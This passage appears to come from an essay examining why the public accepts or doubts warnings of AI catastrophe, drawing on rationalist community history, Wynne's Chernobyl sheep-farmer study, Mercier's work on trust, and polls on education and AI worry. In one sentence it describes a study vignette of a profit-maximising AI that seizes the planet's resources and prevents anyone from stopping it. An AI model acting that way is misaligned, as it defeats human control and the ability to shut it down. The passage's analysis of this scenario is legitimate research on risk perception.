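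Most of Brennan's interviewees insisted that the groups' beliefs did much of the harm. Isolation and overbearing leaders made things worse, but members acted as they did because they thought their theories were true. Jessica Taylor, an AI researcher who knew people in two of the groups, says that some rationalists learn to distrust ordinary experts and then find they can't do better alone. "They do outsource their thinking to others," she told Brennan, "but not to the typical authorities." Brennan adds that the Sequences seem to promise readers a way of thinking that will solve their problems and give them a part in saving humanity, a promise that appeals most to people whose lives are going badly.

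Brennan also defends the wider community as "remarkably functional" and describes it as mostly given to mutual support and vegan barbecues. Brennan's closeness to the community won the trust of people who avoid journalists, but it may also have made the verdict kinder. Nobody has estimated how many such groups to expect among a similar number of young, idealistic people in the Bay Area. Brennan sees the same obsession with psychology in groups there that have nothing to do with rationalism.

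These cases are weak evidence about AI, because the groups mostly went wrong in their theories of the mind and of how to respond to threats. Brennan also finds that groups stayed healthier when they worked on something outside themselves, such as learning to program. But the cases do show that people can reason carefully from a mistaken premise to a disaster, and anyone who asks the public to take drastic steps because of an argument should expect people to bring up these cases.

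### The defence from the record

Rationalists can reply that their methods have worked. Brennan says they were right about Covid when others still claimed that masks were useless, and were among the first to warn about AI. Han, who is far less sympathetic, agrees that they saw early how serious the pandemic would be. AI's growth since then has shown that they were right to pay attention to it, but not yet that they are right about extinction, which depends on several further steps.

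They also point to their openness to criticism. Han grants that they "love self-criticism", and both his essay and Brennan's appeared in *Asterisk*, a magazine that publishes rationalists. Brennan says Yudkowsky surrounds himself with people who disagree with him. Han still thinks the community has turned into a fandom in which writers crave Scott Alexander's approval.

Readers of Alexander's blog disagree about the danger of AI. *The General Social Survey and the ACX Survey* reports that in the 2025 survey, 43% were somewhat or extremely worried about existential risk from AI, 22% were neutral and 35% had little or no worry. If members simply adopted their belief from the culture, we would expect more agreement. But blog readers are a looser group than people who work on AI safety, and people who came to doubt the danger would have had less reason to join or stay in that field.

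Another reply is that outsiders are starting to accept the arguments. Applications to MATS, a programme that matches new safety researchers with mentors, rose about twentyfold in three years, and Transformer reports that it is now almost as hard to get into as Harvard. Some of those applicants were surely persuaded by better evidence. But the study by Ahmed and her colleagues also gives reason to expect growth wherever donors pay for training and jobs. Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe gave similar reasons why university researchers had taken up one popular branch of safety work: free pizza, students' need for advisers, and funders' need for people to fund.

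### What the spread of a belief can tell us

The belief in AI catastrophe spread among friends, readers of the same essays and recipients of the same grants, but this doesn't mean it is unsupported. People also learn about evolution, which is true, from teachers and colleagues who agree with one another.

The number of people who hold a belief is stronger evidence for it if they reached it independently than if they copied one another. Suppose a listener gives a claim a 1% chance, or odds of 1 to 99, and then meets ten careful people who believe it. Suppose also that each would be twice as likely to believe it if it were true as if it were false. If all ten made up their minds independently, she should double the odds ten times, to 1,024 to 99, or about 91%. If one thought it through and the other nine copied him, she should double the odds only once, to 2 to 99, or about 2%.

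Rationalists fall between these cases, because many read the same essays but also checked parts of the argument themselves. Even if they had all copied Yudkowsky, and he would have believed the claim whether or not it was true, the listener should stay at 1%. The listener should go lower only if rationalists were more likely to believe the claim when it was false than when it was true.

A listener who relies on the rationalists' judgment therefore has good reason to discount their agreement. Who thought of the argument matters less to someone who has followed it step by step, but even that person should ask who has been looking for its flaws. A community that spends 20 years writing about a danger will produce far more arguments that the danger is real than arguments that it isn't, and the best objections may come from people who never thought the subject worth their time.

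The basic worry about AI can't be a product of rationalist culture, because it predates LessWrong by decades. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* quotes the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who warned in 1960 that the catastrophe of machines dominating us would come nearer as they became more capable. One early warning is little evidence of how likely that catastrophe is, however.

The same reasoning gives less weight to the academics who used to dismiss AI risk. They too learned from colleagues which ideas were respectable, and ten professors who repeat a colleague's dismissal provide no more independent evidence than ten rationalists who repeat Yudkowsky's warning.

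## The view that the public judges the speaker

People who can't check an argument can often still judge the person making it. A driver who knows nothing about gearboxes can't tell whether hers needs replacing, but she may know that the mechanic earns a commission on new ones and was wrong about her brakes last year. If people treat warnings about AI the same way, they may reject a warning they understand, or accept one they can't follow, because of who gives it.

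### Sheep farmers and government scientists

In May 1986, thunderstorms washed radioactive caesium from the Chernobyl nuclear accident onto the hills of Cumbria, in northern England. In *Misunderstood misunderstanding* (1992), the sociologist Brian Wynne used long interviews with sheep farmers there to explain why many stopped believing government scientists.

The scientists said at first that the fallout would have no effect. On 20 June the government banned the movement and slaughter of sheep in the affected areas. The scientists expected the ban to last about three weeks, but after that the government extended it indefinitely. The scientists advised farmers to keep their lambs because the contamination would soon fall. It didn't, and farmers who had followed the advice lost their compensation because they hadn't sold in time. About 150 Cumbrian farms were still under restrictions when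 Wynne published his paper six years later.

The scientists had based their forecasts on clay soils, which bind caesium so that plants can't take it up. The Cumbrian hills have acid peat, where caesium stays mobile, so the grass kept absorbing it and the lambs kept eating it. All the farmers could see that the forecasts had failed, though few could have found the mistake themselves.

The farmers could also judge what the scientists knew about sheep. To test whether a mineral called bentonite would bind the caesium, the scientists spread it on plots of hillside and fenced sheep in. The farmers said that hill sheep need to roam and would lose condition behind a fence, which would ruin the experiment. The scientists ignored them, but later quietly abandoned the experiment for the reason the farmers had given. One official suggested feeding the sheep straw, which a farmer said no sheep would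 eat.

The farmers also distrusted a claim they couldn't check. Many privately suspected that the caesium came from Sellafield, a nuclear plant close to the worst-affected farms. The scientists replied that the mix of two forms of caesium matched fresh fuel from Chernobyl, not the older fuel at Sellafield. When Wynne's team asked farmers why they didn't believe this, many talked about 1957, when a reactor at the site caught fire and the authorities kept much of what happened secret. The interviewers didn't see at first that this answered their question. The farmers doubted the scientists' claim because of how the authorities had treated them thirty years earlier.

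Scientists later admitted that only about half of the caesium came from Chernobyl, and the rest from other sources, including weapons tests and the 1957 fire at Sellafield. Both the farmers who blamed Sellafield for everything and the scientists who had cleared it were wrong. The farmers' suspicion is also hard to explain as wishful thinking, because contamination from Sellafield would have meant that their land had been affected for longer and would take longer to recover, and some of them had relatives who worked at the plant.

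Wynne lists the questions by which laypeople judge scientific advice, all of which a farmer can answer without knowing any chemistry. They include whether the advice's predictions come true, whether the experts use what other people know, whether they admit mistakes, and whom they work for.

The study covers one community with an unusually bad history with experts, so it can't show how often such judgments turn out to be right. Some of the farmers' complaints also contradict each other. They accused the scientists of having known all along that the contamination would last, and of being too arrogant to notice their own ignorance. Wynne thinks both complaints came from the same threat to the farmers' standing as experts on their own hills, but a less sympathetic reader could conclude that they had stopped believing anything the scientists said. People can also distrust experts and lack background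 at the same time. *Woolly thinking in the field*, a critical Times Higher Education review of a book that seems to be modelled on Wynne's study, points out that the people in the book had great difficulty with the science and rarely knew where to find reliable information.

### How people guard against being misled

Hugo Mercier, a cognitive scientist, thinks people are much less gullible than most psychologists and politicians suppose. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that grew out of effective altruism, he said that people first compare a claim with what they already believe. If the two clash, they reject the claim unless it comes with a good argument or from someone they trust.

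Trust depends on whether the speaker is likely to know the truth and likely to tell it. In Mercier's example, you may trust your brother completely, but not when he advises you to fold in a poker game. In *Epistemic Vigilance*, Sperber and colleagues (2010) argue that a speaker's interests and honesty are a bigger problem for listeners than the speaker's competence, because other people's interests rarely match ours exactly.

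Experiments suggest that this caution is fairly well judged. *How Gullible Are We?* (Mercier, 2017) reviews evidence that people adjust their trust to a speaker's competence and goodwill. When people guess the length of the Nile and then hear somebody else's guess, they move about a third of the way towards it on average. If the two can talk, the one who knows more has more influence. People also respond to arguments, at least when they can check them. For example, they give up a confident wrong answer to a logic puzzle quite easily once somebody shows them the right reasoning.

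An advertisement or television clip is too short for a full argument. Viewers have little to check and often suspect the speaker's motives, so they fall back on what they already believed. Much of the public hears about AI risk this way, from a headline or thirty seconds of an interview.

Traditions of Conflict's *Book Review* agrees with Mercier that people are less gullible than their reputation suggests, but doubts his claim that deception is therefore rare and mostly unsuccessful. If the reviewer is right, judging the speaker is sensible but still fails fairly often.

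### A rationalist's case for ignoring arguments

Scott Alexander, a rationalist, defended this habit in *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, which he first published in 2013 and reposted on his blog Slate Star Codex in 2019. A friend had complained that people lack the basic skill of believing a valid argument when they hear one. Alexander agreed for a few hours, then decided that the skill would be a disaster for most people.

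He had learned this from reading pseudohistory. As a young man he read Immanuel Velikovsky, who rewrote ancient history around planetary catastrophes, and found him obviously correct. Then he found the rebuttals obviously correct, until the replies to them convinced him that Velikovsky was right after all. He stopped going back and forth only when he read other cranks, whose theories seemed just as well proved as Velikovsky's but couldn't all be true. He concluded that he couldn't tell good arguments about ancient history from bad ones and that he should believe archaeology professors. He now won't change his mind because of a new theory of the Bronze Age, even if it makes sense to him.

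Alexander points out that this is correct Bayesian reasoning. If false arguments sound exactly as convincing to him as true ones, being convinced by one is no evidence that it is true, and he should keep the probability he started with. He trusts his own reason on most other subjects, but he thinks people with less education would be unwise to trust theirs, because any politician or swindler could then talk them into anything.

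Alexander also suggests that clever people such as engineers don't learn to be wary of arguments because they have rarely met one above their level. He uses this to explain a study that, as he remembers it, found many engineers among terrorists. That is speculation, but the same theory would help explain why rationalists and some engineers, for whom following arguments has usually worked, are readier than other people to act on an argument for AI catastrophe. He thinks "taking ideas seriously", which Brennan describes as a rationalist virtue, should be the last skill most people learn.

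### The reasoning step by step

Wynne, Mercier and Alexander don't make quite the same argument, but together they support something like this:

1. Most people can't check the technical steps of the argument about AI.
2. To someone who can't check it, a clever false argument sounds about as convincing as a true one.
3. How convincing the argument sounds therefore tells her very little.
4. She can find out something about the speaker: what he knows, what he gains, and whether he or people like him were right before.
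5. Speakers who know more, gain less and have better records are right more often.
6. She should therefore give more weight to the speaker than to how convincing he sounds.

Premise 1 doesn't cover the steps about companies and governments, which many people can judge for themselves. Premise 2 doesn't have to be exactly true. Suppose that 80% of true arguments and 60% of false ones convince a listener. If she gave a claim a 10% chance of being true before hearing a convincing argument for it, she should give it about 13% afterward, so she loses little by ignoring the argument.

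People most often misuse premise 5. A mechanic on commission would recommend a new gearbox whether or not the car needed one, so his advice is worthless as evidence. But the car may still need one, and a speaker who profits from his warning may likewise be right.

### When the warning is true

This rule protects a listener from most clever falsehoods, but it also makes her miss unfamiliar truths. The first person to notice a new danger makes a claim that conflicts with what people believe, has few respected allies and has no record on the subject. Alexander thinks that people who never learned to ignore arguments are more likely to become cranks or terrorists, but he admits that only they can discover that "something basic and unquestionable is wrong" and persuade others to consider it. Mercier also thinks that the main problem today is that people reject accurate information, not that they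 believe lies.

Track records are an especially poor guide to warnings of extinction. Nobody would have survived a correct one, so anyone who looks back will find only false alarms and dangers that haven't arrived yet, whether the risk was tiny or large.

The consequences of a mistake also differ. Not much happens to Alexander if he ignores a true theory about the Bronze Age, but a society that ignores a true warning about AI could lose everything. However, a speaker can always claim that the stakes are enormous, and a listener who gave in each time would be easy to exploit. Philosophers call an extreme version of this Pascal's mugging, in which a stranger demands money and threatens an astronomically large harm if he doesn't get it. Alexander has never heard a coherent answer to the mugger, or met anyone who fully accepts the argument and lives by it.

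As a compromise, Alexander says, doctors ignore most exciting new studies until other researchers have repeated them and institutions have evaluated the results. The nearest equivalent for AI is the *International AI Safety Report*, which still finds the evidence on loss of control insufficient. A listener who waits for a firmer verdict is acting as a careful doctor would, but she may be waiting too long if powerful AI arrives as soon as some rationalists expect.

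### Trust in the people who build AI

In September 2026, a Quinnipiac University poll found that 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, the people best placed to know what AI systems can do. That includes 45% who had no trust at all. Another 21% had some trust and 3% had a lot. In March, another Quinnipiac poll, of 1,397 adults, found that 76% thought businesses in general were not open enough about their use of AI.

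Scientists who work on AI do better than that, but worse than other scientists. Walter, Ophir and colleagues (2025), in *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative*, asked a panel drawn from a national probability sample to rate AI scientists, climate scientists and scientists in general on 13 points. The ratings run from 1 to 5, and higher is better. These are some of the averages:

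| | AI scientists, 2025 | Scientists in general, 2025 | Climate scientists, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competent | 3.65 | 3.91 | 3.83 |
| Trustworthy | 2.97 | 3.56 | 3.62 |
| Share my values | 2.67 | 3.19 | 3.31 |
| Unintended consequences | 2.33 | 2.85 | 2.99 |

Walter and colleagues emphasise the bottom row, where AI scientists got their lowest score. But the largest gap between AI scientists and scientists in general was in trustworthiness, at 0.59 points, more than twice the gap in competence. We would expect this if people judge a speaker's honesty separately from their knowledge. Americans think AI scientists are nearly as competent as other scientists, but are less sure they can trust them.

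The ratings of AI scientists hardly changed between 2024 and 2025, so the novelty of chatbots probably doesn't explain them. Politics also explains little, since liberals rated AI scientists only 0.28 points higher than conservatives did in 2025, compared with a gap of 1.32 points for climate scientists. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI Perceived More Negatively than Climate Science or Science in General*, Walter says that AI has not been politicised in the United States, "at least not yet". The survey didn't separate scientists who warn about AI from those who build it, and some respondents may have been thinking of company heads.

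Low trust doesn't necessarily make people less afraid. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 73% were concerned that AI could threaten human survival and 74% had little or no trust in the leaders. These figures add up to 147%, so at least 47% of respondents must have been both concerned and distrustful. People have more reason to fear a technology if they distrust those in charge of it. In the same poll, 86% supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development, as we would expect if people don't want to rely on the companies' own assurances.

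Distrust could therefore make people doubt what a company head says about AI and also make them more afraid of what his company will do. It is a better predictor of how they react to a warning from him than of how dangerous they think AI is.

### Confession, advertising or a bid for favourable rules

When the head of an AI company warns that AI could kill everyone, a listener can take it as a confession. People don't usually call their own product dangerous unless it is, and courts give extra weight to statements that harm the person who makes them. But the listener may then ask why the executive doesn't stop. The executive may answer that a less careful rival would build the AI anyway. Mercier observes that people who have seen a real conspiracy tend to be frightened and keep quiet, while people who merely have a theory about one will talk about it to anybody. A listener may doubt the executive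 for a similar reason, wondering whether someone who feared extinction would raise money to build AI.

A listener can also take the warning as advertising. A machine capable of overthrowing humanity could presumably also do ordinary business work such as accounting, so the warning may impress customers and investors more than a boast would.

A listener may also suspect that the speaker wants rules that would benefit their own company. Licences and safety audits cost money that a large company can spare more easily than a small one, and an agreement to slow down could protect whichever company is ahead. The listener can suspect this and still think the danger might be real.

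One way to tell these motives apart is to see how the warning harms the speaker's own interests. Mercier describes gazelles that jump on the spot when wild dogs approach. A sick or injured gazelle can't do this, so the dogs can rely on it as a sign that the animal would outrun them. A company head who wanted only publicity would have no reason to accept limits on his own company, and one who wanted favourable rules would choose limits that hurt his rivals more.

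By this test, the best-known warning of 2026 is hard to classify. On 12 September, Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. According to the news agency ANI, he proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the industry coordinate its pace of progress, and that countries cooperate. Anthropic promised to admit evaluators whatever other companies did, and Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to match it. Outsiders who can see a company's work may embarrass it, so the promise could hurt Anthropic. A sceptic can reply that Anthropic gives up little until the evaluators object to something profitable. Coordination on pace would also restrain Anthropic's competitors, not only Anthropic.

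### New speakers in 2026

People who distrust company heads could hear similar warnings from others that year. Employees of AI laboratories published a letter in July, and researchers including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio published a paper in September.

Employees know what happens inside the companies and have less to gain from publicity than their employers. Signing a letter may annoy a manager, but resigning, as Jacob Coxon did, costs a salary. Even so, one resignation is weaker evidence than it seems. Suppose a company has 1,000 employees, and each independently has a 0.5% chance of resigning in protest if the danger is serious and a 0.1% chance if it isn't. The chance that at least one resigns is 99% if the danger is serious, but still 63% if it isn't. A listener would learn more from the number who resigned, which would average five if the danger is serious and one if it isn't.

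Hinton and Bengio are hard to dismiss as ignorant or as outsiders, because they won the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, for their work on neural networks. But Yann LeCun, who shared the award, thinks people exaggerate the danger. Someone who trusts the most distinguished experts therefore can't use the award to choose between them.

These newer speakers also make it easier to distinguish this view from Kahan's. If people judge a speaker by what he knows and what he gains, a warning should persuade them most when it goes against his interests, whatever his politics. Kahan's view is that people follow their group, so a speaker from their own side should persuade them most, even if he profits. Both explanations probably matter, since in focus groups warnings that went against the speakers' interests persuaded liberals more than conservatives, although both groups had the same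 facts about what the speakers stood to gain.

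## Whether education and technical knowledge change views of AI risk

The original knowledge-deficit view predicts that people who know more about AI will be calmer about it, while the rationalist version predicts that they will worry more about losing control of it. Testing either prediction requires measuring what people know, and surveys do this in four ways that are easy to confuse.

Years of schooling are the easiest measure of education to record, and pollsters usually just ask whether someone has a college degree. A STEM degree or a job in technology sounds more relevant, but a technology job could be in sales. A test of AI knowledge measures what people can answer correctly, whereas self-ratings measure only what they think they know. How often people use AI may show even less about their knowledge.

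A person can score high on one of these measures and low on another. A retired judge may have 20 years of schooling and no idea how developers train a chatbot, and a teenager who uses one every day may not know either. In a poll by Quinnipiac University (2025), 12% of Americans felt they knew a great deal about AI and another 35% a good amount, but such answers reflect confidence as well as knowledge.

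### Americans with and without a degree

College graduates are more hopeful about AI than other Americans, but they are about as likely to worry that it will end humanity. YouGov (2026) surveyed 1,099 adult citizens from its opt-in panel between 31 March and 2 April. Among those with a college degree, 42% expected AI to have a positive effect on society, compared with 25% of those without one. But 43% of graduates and 46% of non-graduates were very or somewhat concerned that AI would cause the end of the human race. That 3-point difference is too small to be meaningful, since even with a random sample, the margin of error for comparing groups of this size would be about 8 points.

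People without a degree were more than twice as likely as graduates to say they weren't sure (22% against 10%), and much less likely to say they were unconcerned (32% against 48%). Among people who gave an opinion, 59% of those without a degree were concerned about extinction, compared with 47% of graduates.

For several other dangers, graduates were the more concerned group:

| Possible result of AI | Concerned, no degree | Concerned, degree | Not sure, no degree | Not sure, degree |
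|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal activities | 61% | 82% | 24% | 8% |
| Harmful weapons | 69% | 79% | 15% | 9% |
| Worse mental health | 68% | 79% | 18% | 7% |
| Stronger social biases | 63% | 70% | 23% | 11% |
| Replacement of human jobs | 76% | 76% | 10% | 6% |
| End of the human race | 46% | 43% | 22% | 10% |

Graduates were more likely to have an opinion about every item in the table. They also tended towards concern about crime and weapons and away from concern about extinction, which a greater willingness to answer wouldn't explain. Their priorities look more like those of AI researchers, who also worry more about misuse than about machines with badly set goals. Graduates were more likely than non-graduates to be somewhat concerned about crime, weapons, mental health or bias, but about as likely to be very concerned.

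Jobs are an exception. Equal shares of graduates and non-graduates were concerned, but 48% of non-graduates were very concerned, compared with 40% of graduates. The Center Square's *Poll* (2026), a June survey of registered voters, also found more worry about jobs among people with less education. They may be right that their jobs are more at risk, so this difference needn't come from ignorance about AI.

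YouGov's tables don't show what people studied, so these figures group biology graduates with history graduates. The figures also can't separate the effect of a degree from the effect of the higher income that often comes with it.

### People who have worked in technology

A separate YouGov survey comes closer to measuring technical experience. In February and March 2026, YouGov asked 2,177 adult citizens how concerned they were that a technology would cause the end of the human race. Among people who had ever worked in the technology industry, 43% were concerned and 51% were not. Among all adults, 41% were concerned and 45% were not. Those who had worked in technology were again more likely to have an opinion. Among people with an opinion, the share who were concerned was almost the same in both groups, at 46% of those who had worked in technology and 48% of all adults.

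Technology workers were somewhat more likely to think that a technology would eventually become more intelligent than people (54% against 46%), and about a fifth of each group thought one already had. Believing that a technology will surpass human intelligence is close to accepting the first step of the argument for AI risk. If that step were all that technology workers needed to become more afraid, their fear should have been higher, but it was not noticeably so.

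This comparison is weaker evidence than it looks. The question was about "a technology", so a respondent could have had nuclear weapons or an engineered virus in mind. The industry also employs accountants and lawyers, who may know little about AI. YouGov doesn't say how many technology workers took part, but they made up 15% of the sample in its spring survey. The same share here would be about 330 people, with a margin of error of at least 5 points, so the survey could easily have missed a moderate difference in either direction.

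AI researchers are a better test of the effect of technical knowledge, but their views don't support a simple prediction either. As a group, AI professionals are far more hopeful about AI than the public. Yet in each of AI Impacts' last two surveys, at least half of the researchers put the chance of extinction or a similar catastrophe at 5% or more.

### Self-rated knowledge and 16 worries about AI

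Clearer Thinking, a website about reasoning and decision-making, ran the most detailed study of self-rated AI knowledge. In October 2025, it recruited 403 people in the United States through its own platform, Positly. Participants rated their knowledge of AI and their general concern about it, then rated 16 specific problems from 0 (not at all concerned) to 4 (extremely concerned). Travis M. reports the results in *Study Report*.

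More participants expressed high concern about AI's effects on society (55%) than about its effects on their own lives (35%). Misinformation, including deepfakes, ranked first among the 16 worries, followed by scams and authoritarian control. Superintelligence ranked thirteenth, and the possibility that AI systems might suffer came last by a wide margin.

People who worried about one problem tended to worry about the others, so Travis M. averaged each person's 16 ratings to measure overall concern. The median was 2.63. Self-rated knowledge of AI had almost no relation to this average (rank correlation −0.06), and there was no sign of a curved relationship in which concern rises with knowledge and then falls. With 403 people, the true correlation probably lies between about −0.16 and 0.04, so there may be a weak link, but a strong one is unlikely.

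The study provides no reliable evidence about experts. Only ten of the 403 volunteers called themselves experts, and four of those claimed to be world-class, which seems like a lot for a group this size. Only one participant reported having no knowledge of AI.

Education didn't predict overall concern either. It was one of 12 traits in a statistical model that also covered sex, age, income, social class, how urban people's surroundings were, religion, spirituality and several measures of political views. Only being a woman and being spiritual predicted more concern, with coefficients of 0.25 and 0.12. The model explained 8% of the variance in concern, so using all 12 traits to predict a participant's concern would be only slightly more accurate than guessing the average.

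Such a model can overlook a trait that overlaps with others, as education does with income and class. But education and self-rated knowledge also had no correlation above 0.15 with any of the 16 worries taken separately. A few other traits did:

- More spiritual people worried more about autonomous weapons (a correlation of 0.25), relationships with AI (0.21), superintelligence (0.20) and AI suffering (0.16).
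- More religious people worried more about relationships with AI (0.19) and AI suffering (0.16).
- Women worried more about autonomous weapons and inequality (both 0.17).
- More conservative people worried less about inequality (−0.22) and about bias and discrimination (−0.16).

The study also included an experiment in which 200 randomly assigned participants saw a one-sentence definition of each problem, and 203 saw the same sentence followed by a longer description with examples. For superintelligence, the longer text was a short version of the rationalist argument. It described a machine that aims to make as much money as possible and therefore tries to take over the planet's resources and prevent anyone from stopping it.

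The longer descriptions raised average concern by 0.14 points, which was not statistically significant. Travis M. concludes that basic information is unlikely to change people's minds much. That may be right, but judging by the spread of the ratings, the margin of error was nearly 0.2 points, so the real effect could be zero or as much as a third of a point. The result is also an average over all 16 problems, including familiar ones such as scams, where a longer description probably adds little. The descriptions could have had a larger effect on concern about superintelligence that the average doesn't show.

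Everyone in the sample had volunteered to take online studies, and 74% claimed at least moderate knowledge of AI, so the sample included few people who know little about it. Clearer Thinking also seems sympathetic to the AI safety community, since its article refers readers to a newsletter about superintelligence and quotes the safety organisation BlueDot Impact with approval. That sympathy could have influenced the list of worries, which includes AI suffering but not the energy and water that data centres use. It is less likely to explain the experiment's result, because someone who wanted the public to take AI risk seriously would presumably have hoped for a larger effect.

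### Tested knowledge, use and fear

Tests of knowledge avoid the problem that people misjudge what they know. *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity* (Tully, Longoni and Appel, 2025) used two multiple-choice tests, with 25 and 17 questions, to examine whether people who understand AI are more willing to use it. In four small polls, 64% to 74% of respondents predicted that people who knew more would want to use AI more. All 36 executives whom the researchers asked at a European insurance company said they would aim AI products at customers who knew more.

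The opposite was true. The correlations below are calculated from the paper's test statistics. A negative correlation means that people with lower scores were more willing to use AI.

| Participants | Measure of willingness | Correlation with test score |
|---|---|---|
| 234 undergraduates | Would use a chatbot for assignments | −0.23 |
| 401 online workers | Had used five kinds of AI tool | −0.28 |
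| 1,006 US adults | Preferred AI to a human for five tasks | −0.32 |
| 1,000 online participants | General readiness to adopt AI | −0.07 |
| 1,099 online workers | Preferred AI to a human for 26 tasks | −0.19 |

In another of the paper's studies, people in countries with less AI expertise were also more welcoming towards AI products. The study compared only 27 countries, which differ in many other ways, but the link remained after the researchers controlled for schooling, income and life expectancy.

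Tully and colleagues think AI seems more magical to people who don't know how it works. Someone who hears that a program can predict which jokes are funny may assume it has a sense of humour, and feel awe. Someone who knows more will suppose it has found patterns in a large collection of jokes. To test this, they gave 1,006 people either tasks that seem to need human qualities, such as writing an opinion piece, or tasks that don't, such as checking facts. People with lower scores for AI knowledge were more willing to hand the first kind of task to AI, and people with higher scores were more willing to hand over the second.

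One study also measured fear, which bears directly on the knowledge-deficit view. Participants rated how much they feared that AI would turn against humans, make them obsolete, or make them lose their humanity or their ability to connect with each other. People who knew less were more afraid, even though they were slightly more willing to use AI. The link between knowledge and fear was weak, with a correlation of about −0.11. Someone whose knowledge score was one standard deviation above average was only about 0.2 points less afraid on a seven-point scale.

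This result counts against the rationalist prediction but doesn't refute it. Only one of the four fears resembles a fear of losing control of AI. Two chatbots also wrote the test questions from a list of general skills, so a person could do well on it without knowing why a machine trained to get high scores might learn the wrong goal. People who know more about AI may be less afraid because it seems less mysterious to them, but the fear that rationalists want to teach depends on knowing how developers train AI.

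The finding about use is also disputed. In *AI Receptivity or AI Adoption Breadth?*, Inouzhe Valdes (2026) reanalysed the data from the 401 online workers, who had said how often they used image generators, productivity tools, website designers, health apps and writing assistants such as ChatGPT. For the first four kinds of tool, the link between greater knowledge and lower use was strong. The odds that a person had tried one of these tools were about a third lower with each standard deviation of extra knowledge. For writing assistants, the link was weak, and whether it was statistically significant depended on which other traits the model allowed for.

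For each of the four less common kinds of tool, 65% to 78% of participants had never used it. Someone who clicks at random will do badly on a test and also claim to use several of these tools, so careless answers could help produce the pattern. Neither paper settles whether they do. Tully and colleagues screened out people who failed an attention check at the start, but some who passed may have become careless later. In their study of undergraduates, 42% failed a check near the end. Leaving them out didn't change whether that study's result was significant, so carelessness can't easily explain the whole pattern, but it may exaggerate it.

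### How hope can rise without fear falling

People can expect AI to do good and still fear a catastrophe, as many AI researchers do. Education could therefore raise people's estimates of the benefits without changing their estimates of the danger.

Graduates are probably more hopeful partly because they expect to gain more. In YouGov's spring survey, 40% of graduates thought AI would have a positive effect on their own lives, compared with 25% of people without a degree. Almost equal shares expected a negative effect (29% and 28%). A consultant who finishes her reports in half the time has good reason to like AI, but she can't tell from that whether a much more capable system would obey its makers.

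Familiarity may work in a similar way. In the same survey, 57% of graduates trusted AI at least a fair amount to provide accurate information, compared with 42% of non-graduates. For ethical decisions, the figures were 22% and 24%. People can check whether a chatbot gives the right date for a battle, and they may come to trust it with such questions, but daily use doesn't show them how an AI system would behave if it had the power to resist them.

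Selection probably also affects views among people who work on AI, since those who expect it to do harm are less likely to join the field. AI safety researchers are an exception, because they often joined because they feared AI. Technical knowledge is therefore associated with optimism in one part of the field and with alarm in another, and neither association shows how the knowledge affected people's views.

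In *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors*, a review of 251 studies, Biały, Elliot and Meckin (2025) argue that support for AI is "not merely a function of knowledge or technological literacy" but also depends on cultural meanings, ethics and trust in institutions. A person may accept a program that helps her doctor read a scan but object to one that helps the police watch her street, without knowing how either works. The review also found that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that could match people at almost any mental task, was almost absent from the studies. Most of what researchers know about education and attitudes to AI therefore concerns uses such as medical imaging and police surveillance, and may not apply to views on extinction risk.

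### How much of the knowledge-deficit view survives

The original version is partly right about the direction. Graduates are more hopeful about AI, and people who score higher on tests of AI knowledge think it more capable and fear it very slightly less. But people who score higher are also mostly less eager to use AI, so there is little reason to expect that educating the public would make people more enthusiastic about it, even if it made them calmer.

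None of the four measures supports the rationalist version. People who have more schooling, work in technology or rate their own knowledge higher are not noticeably more afraid of extinction, and people who score higher on tests of knowledge are slightly less afraid. People also don't seem to need much technical background to be afraid, since nearly half of Americans without a degree worry that AI will end the human race.

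A rationalist can fairly reply that none of these measures shows whether people understand the argument. A software engineer may have built payment systems for 20 years without asking how an AI system gets its goals. But if even a career in technology doesn't provide the missing background, that background must be a particular set of ideas about AI. Most people who know those ideas learned them from someone who was already worried, so researchers would have to separate the effect of understanding the ideas from the effect of choosing to read about them.

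A flat average could also hide opposite trends among people with different worldviews, as it did with climate change. In that case, the result would support Kahan's theory more than the idea that knowledge makes no difference.

### An experiment that could test it

Only random assignment can show whether knowledge changes people's views of AI risk, because people otherwise choose how much to learn. Tully and colleagues call for research on whether teaching people about AI changes their willingness to use it, but warn that knowledge is hard to improve in a short time. The Clearer Thinking study showed participants only a few paragraphs on a screen, which is not a serious attempt to teach them.

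A better experiment would randomly assign people to one of two courses, each lasting several weeks. One would teach how developers train AI systems and why a system that scores well may not have the goal they intended. It would not cover catastrophe. The other would cover an unrelated subject, such as geology. At the end, a randomly chosen half of each course would read the full argument for existential risk, and everyone would estimate the danger.

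This design produces four groups. The rationalist version predicts that the argument will have a much larger effect on people who took the AI course, because they have the background to follow it. Suppose the argument raises the share who are concerned about extinction from 45% to 50% among people who studied geology, and from 45% to 65% among those who studied AI. That would mean a lack of background was limiting the argument's effect on the geology group. If the share rises by the same amount in both groups, the background made no difference to the argument's effect. The original version predicts that the AI course will make people calmer, whether or not they read the argument.

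Researchers would need about 3,100 people, or about 780 in each of the four groups, to have an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point difference between the two effects. They should also test whether people learned what the course taught. Their comparison should include everyone they assigned, even those who dropped out, because the groups would no longer be comparable if they ignored students who left out of boredom or fear. A committee that included both worried and unworried AI researchers could agree on the teaching material, which would make it harder to dismiss the result as the effect of a biased teacher.

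Universities could test more cheaply whether learning about AI changes people's views of its risks. When too many students apply for a course on AI, the university could assign places by lottery, and researchers could survey the winners and losers a year later. The results would cover only students who wanted to learn about AI, not the whole public. But the lottery would remove the main weakness of existing surveys, which is that people who know more about AI also differ in the traits that led them to study it.

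## Whether worldview and party divide people over AI risk

Kahan's theory predicts that if people's views on AI have become a sign of group membership, the gap between the groups will be widest among the best informed. Polls since 2021 show that Republicans used to be more worried about AI than Democrats, but that Democrats are now more worried. The polls provide much less evidence about whether knowledge widens the gap.

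### Cultural values and AI before ChatGPT

O'Shaughnessy, Schiff and colleagues (2023), in *What governs attitudes toward artificial intelligence adoption and governance?*, used Kahan's worldview scales to study attitudes toward AI. In April and May 2021, a year and a half before OpenAI released ChatGPT, they surveyed 3,524 American adults and 425 master's students. The adults came from an online platform that fills quotas for age, sex, race and region. The students had just taken a graduate course in AI at Georgia Tech. Nearly all the students had worked in STEM, but only 11.8% had worked directly in AI.

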